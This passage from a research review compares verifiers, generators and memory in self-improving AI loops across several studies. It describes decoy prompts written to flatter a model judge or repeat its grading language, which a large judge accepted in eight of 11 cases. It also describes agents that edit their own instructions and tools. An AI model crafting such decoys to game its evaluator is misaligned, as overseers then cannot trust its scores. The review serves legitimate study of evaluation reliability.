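All four had built their functions from the same four polynomial terms, and the search could adjust only the coefficients. Gideoni and colleagues increased the number of terms to eight and rescaled the polynomials, which made calculations with higher-order terms more accurate. ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods then reached 0.3482 for the same $20. On these rounded figures, the new formulation improved the limit about twenty times as much as the earlier searches had.

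The new formulation widened the set of functions that the generator could propose and the verifier could score. It changed the verifier in that it required a new scoring program, but it did not reduce the verifier's errors. The best function in the old set gave a limit of about 0.3521, so a more careful check of that set would not have found a better one.

The researchers also tried the reverse on three other problems. When they limited circles to a radius of 0.1, all three methods found the same packing, with a total of 2.514 instead of about 2.64. Restricting the functions in two other problems had a similar effect. These results are less surprising, since excluding the best solutions has to lower the best possible score. A larger set isn't always better. Calculation errors returned with more than eight polynomial terms, and a wider search can make good candidates rarer.

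### A fixed gate or a model judge

*Local-First RSI* (Wang and Kong, 2026) replaced the verifier in a loop that ran entirely on one laptop. An 8-billion-parameter model rewrote a prompt that told a 4-billion-parameter model how to condense text. A fixed program gave the condensed text a score of up to 2, based on whether it kept certain items and rules. The loop accepted a new prompt only if it clearly outscored the old one on the same texts.

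One experiment compared the fixed gate with a 32-billion-parameter model judge. Each was given a prompt that raised the true score by about 1.1 points, along with decoys written to please a judge. Some decoys flattered the reader, and others repeated the language of the grading instructions. Across three trials with 11 decoys in total, the fixed gate accepted the good prompt every time and rejected every decoy. The judge accepted eight decoys and never accepted the good prompt.

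The result is striking but narrow. The three trials used the same good prompt, and the 11 decoys came in only five styles. The fixed gate's scoring program also defined what counted as a true improvement, so the gate could hardly disagree with that standard except through noise. The trials tested single decisions and did not follow two complete loops over many rounds, so they show that this judge would have selected the wrong changes, but not how much worse the final system would have been.

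The gate's statistical rule also mattered. Early versions of the loop went 30 rounds without accepting a change, even though new prompts scored higher on average. One cause was that the gate pooled scores from easy and hard texts. The loop began to accept changes after Wang and Kong introduced finer scores and paired comparisons. They also credit a fuller failure report, which included an example of failed condensed text, so the effect of the new rule is hard to separate from that of better feedback.

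Another experiment varied the input the model received when it wrote a new prompt. Each average comes from three runs of ten rounds. The starting prompt scored 0.650.

| Information for the next attempt | Average final score |
|---|---|
| Examples of failed output | 1.733 |
| Summaries of past changes | 1.692 |
| Both | 1.592 |

Scoring the same final prompt again could change its result by up to 0.4, so these averages are indistinguishable. Wang and Kong found no measurable benefit from adding summaries to examples of failure. Every version carried the accepted prompt into the next round, so this result doesn't show that the loop worked without a record.

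### Experiments that favour the record

In one of the best-known early ablations, several parts of the loop contributed to performance. *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) described an agent that used GPT-4 to explore the video game Minecraft. The agent chose its own tasks, wrote programs to complete them and stored the successful programs in a skill library. When the researchers removed the step in which a second copy of GPT-4 judged success, the number of different items the agent discovered fell by 73%. Choosing tasks at random instead of by difficulty cut the number by 93%. Without the skill library, the agent's progress levelled off in the later stages. The choice of tasks therefore mattered more than the verifier, although it belongs to neither the generator nor the record.

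In a more recent graphics experiment, the record had a larger effect than one of the verifiers. *VETR* (Ma, Ai and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that edits a program describing a three-dimensional scene until the rendered image matches a target. After each edit, a visual verifier compares the two images and suggests what to change. The researchers removed one component at a time on 280 tasks and used separate measures of error for the images' content and their pixels.

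| Change | Increase in content error | Increase in pixel error |
|---|---|---|
| Keep 3 recent messages instead of 24 | 48.5% | 79.0% |
| Share one memory between generator and verifier | 12.7% | 23.7% |
| Remove the visual verifier | 6.6% | 28.2% |

The history here lasts for only one task, so the result concerns short-term memory rather than lessons carried between tasks. The history also contains the verifier's earlier comments, so shortening it removes some of the verifier's influence too. Even without the visual verifier, the system kept another check, an *execution refiner* that examines which edits took effect when the program ran, builds repaired versions and checks them.

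In a separate test on 27 harder tasks, disabling the refiner reduced the system's average improvement over a single attempt from 54.5% to 35.3% with GPT-5.6-luna and from 56.2% to 30.1% with Qwen3.8-27B. The visual verifier's small effect therefore does not show that checking matters little in this system. However, the refiner can run a program up to six extra times after each proposal, and Ma and colleagues did not give the version without it the same amount of computation.

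The formal-verification study by Jiang and colleagues comes closer to testing components in combination. Their improved agent ran diagnostic tests to investigate repeated failures and kept notes on the results for later rounds. The researchers removed the tests and the notes separately. The simple loop had neither, but it also lacked the detector that started an investigation. Each figure is an average over three 24-hour runs.

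| Version | Lean problems proved | Verus tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Simple loop | 49.4% | 33.4% |
| Notes without diagnostic tests | 63.4% | 33.0% |
| Diagnostic tests without notes | 60.9% | 36.7% |
| Both | 71.2% | 59.2% |

On the Verus tasks, notes without diagnostic tests did no better than the simple loop and tests without notes added only 3.3 points, while the two together added 25.8. Removing the tests from the full version lowered the score by 26.2 points and removing the notes lowered it by 22.5, so adding the losses from the two ablations would give almost twice the total gain. This is probably because notes are of little use without test results to store, and the agent can't use results it has forgotten by the next round. Without notes, the agent tested its explanations almost as often but changed its plans less often in response to the results.

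On the Lean problems, each component helped alone, and their combined gain was slightly less than the sum of their separate gains. The notes mattered more than the tests on Lean and less on Verus, but both differences are smaller than the typical variation between runs, so they do not establish a ranking. All the versions kept the proof checker or program verifier, their accepted edits and their ordinary logs, so the experiment shows the value of better notes and diagnosis in a loop that already has a strong verifier.

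### A search without benchmark scores

*SelfSearch* (Yang, Kong and Jo, 2026) removed benchmark scores from the search altogether. A coding agent edited its own instructions and tools, and the edited agent made the next edit. Each agent could read records of earlier edits, including the reasoning, the errors and the results of local checks. The researchers ran two lines of agents for ten generations and tested the final agents rather than the best from each line.

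The average success rate of the two final agents exceeded the starting rate for both model families on all three benchmarks. The largest gain was on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, where one agent's success rate rose from 43.8% to 55.1%. Agents built some of the new tools to deal with difficulties they had while editing. For example, an agent that could not read a long record built a text-search tool, which a later agent used to find related code in a software task.

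Removing the records of earlier edits lowered average success on 120 software tasks by 2.1 points in one model family and 2.9 in the other. Those differences amount to 5 and 7 successes out of 240 attempts. The direction of the result is encouraging, but its size is very uncertain because Yang and colleagues ran one search for each version and model family.

The search still contained verification. Agents ran local tests on their changes, and a fixed program checked that each new agent could run. During pilot searches, the researchers also read the agents' edits and refined the instructions accordingly. But the search had no gate based on performance. Two comparison methods had such a gate and performed about as well at a higher cost, but they scored each agent on only ten tasks. For an agent that solves 80% of tasks, a score on ten tasks has a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points.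 The comparison therefore suggests that a very noisy gate adds little, but it doesn't establish that gates are unnecessary.

### The case for each component

Chojecki argues for improving the verifier first, and proves that for any fixed amount of generator noise, a sufficiently precise verifier guarantees improvement on average if the learning step is small enough and the verifier's scores agree to some degree with true performance. In the earlier example of the Variance Inequality, with an alignment of 0.8, ηL of 0.1 and generator noise of 5, the guarantee holds for any verifier noise below 10.36. But the same formula gives a matching guarantee for a sufficiently precise generator. With the same alignment and ηL, if generator noise exceeds 15.36, there is no guarantee even with a noiseless verifier.

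A better argument for the verifier is that the other components depend on it. Without a verifier, a record preserves good and bad attempts alike, and more rounds bring no improvement. The decoy experiment supports this, since a loop with that judge would have carried the wrong prompts into later rounds. The argument is strongest when false positives are common or the generator can learn to trigger them, and weakest when a reliable check is already in place.

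The argument for the generator is that changing the model can greatly change the result. The starting agent in SelfSearch solved 43.8% of the Terminal-Bench tasks with GPT-5.6 Luna and 65.2% with DeepSeek V4 Flash. That difference of 21.4 points is almost twice the largest gain from ten generations of self-editing, although the DeepSeek version cost 42% more per task. In McAndrews's experiment, too, changing the model mattered far more than adding execution feedback. The gains from random rewards also suggest that the verifier is not responsible for all the improvement during training. However, a stronger model does not make its verifier more accurate, and a loop that accepts wrong answers will still train the model to produce them.

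The main argument for the record is that its benefits can accumulate. A better generator or verifier improves every round, but only a record lets one round start from the results of the last, as in AlphaEvolve's 15 rounds of edits to one program. The Verus results show that the content of the record can matter greatly. Wang and Kong's results show that adding more content may not help if the loop already keeps the accepted version and shows the model its failures.

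Reformulating a problem can improve the best result that every search method can reach, and it can take very little compute. But people devised the new formulation of the uncertainty problem, and none of the search systems tested could have done so. A developer who reformulates a task also has to confirm that a better score still means a better answer to the original question. This was easy to confirm for the uncertainty problem because functions with more terms still give valid bounds on the same constant.

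A resource limit can matter as much as a learned improvement. In the robot experiment, each task normally allowed 14 requests to the model. Raising the limit to 20 increased the starting version's score from 42 to 68 of 99 episodes without any learning. It also reduced the lead of three improved versions from 35–42 episodes to 15–21, because much of what the loop had learned was how to do the same work in fewer requests.
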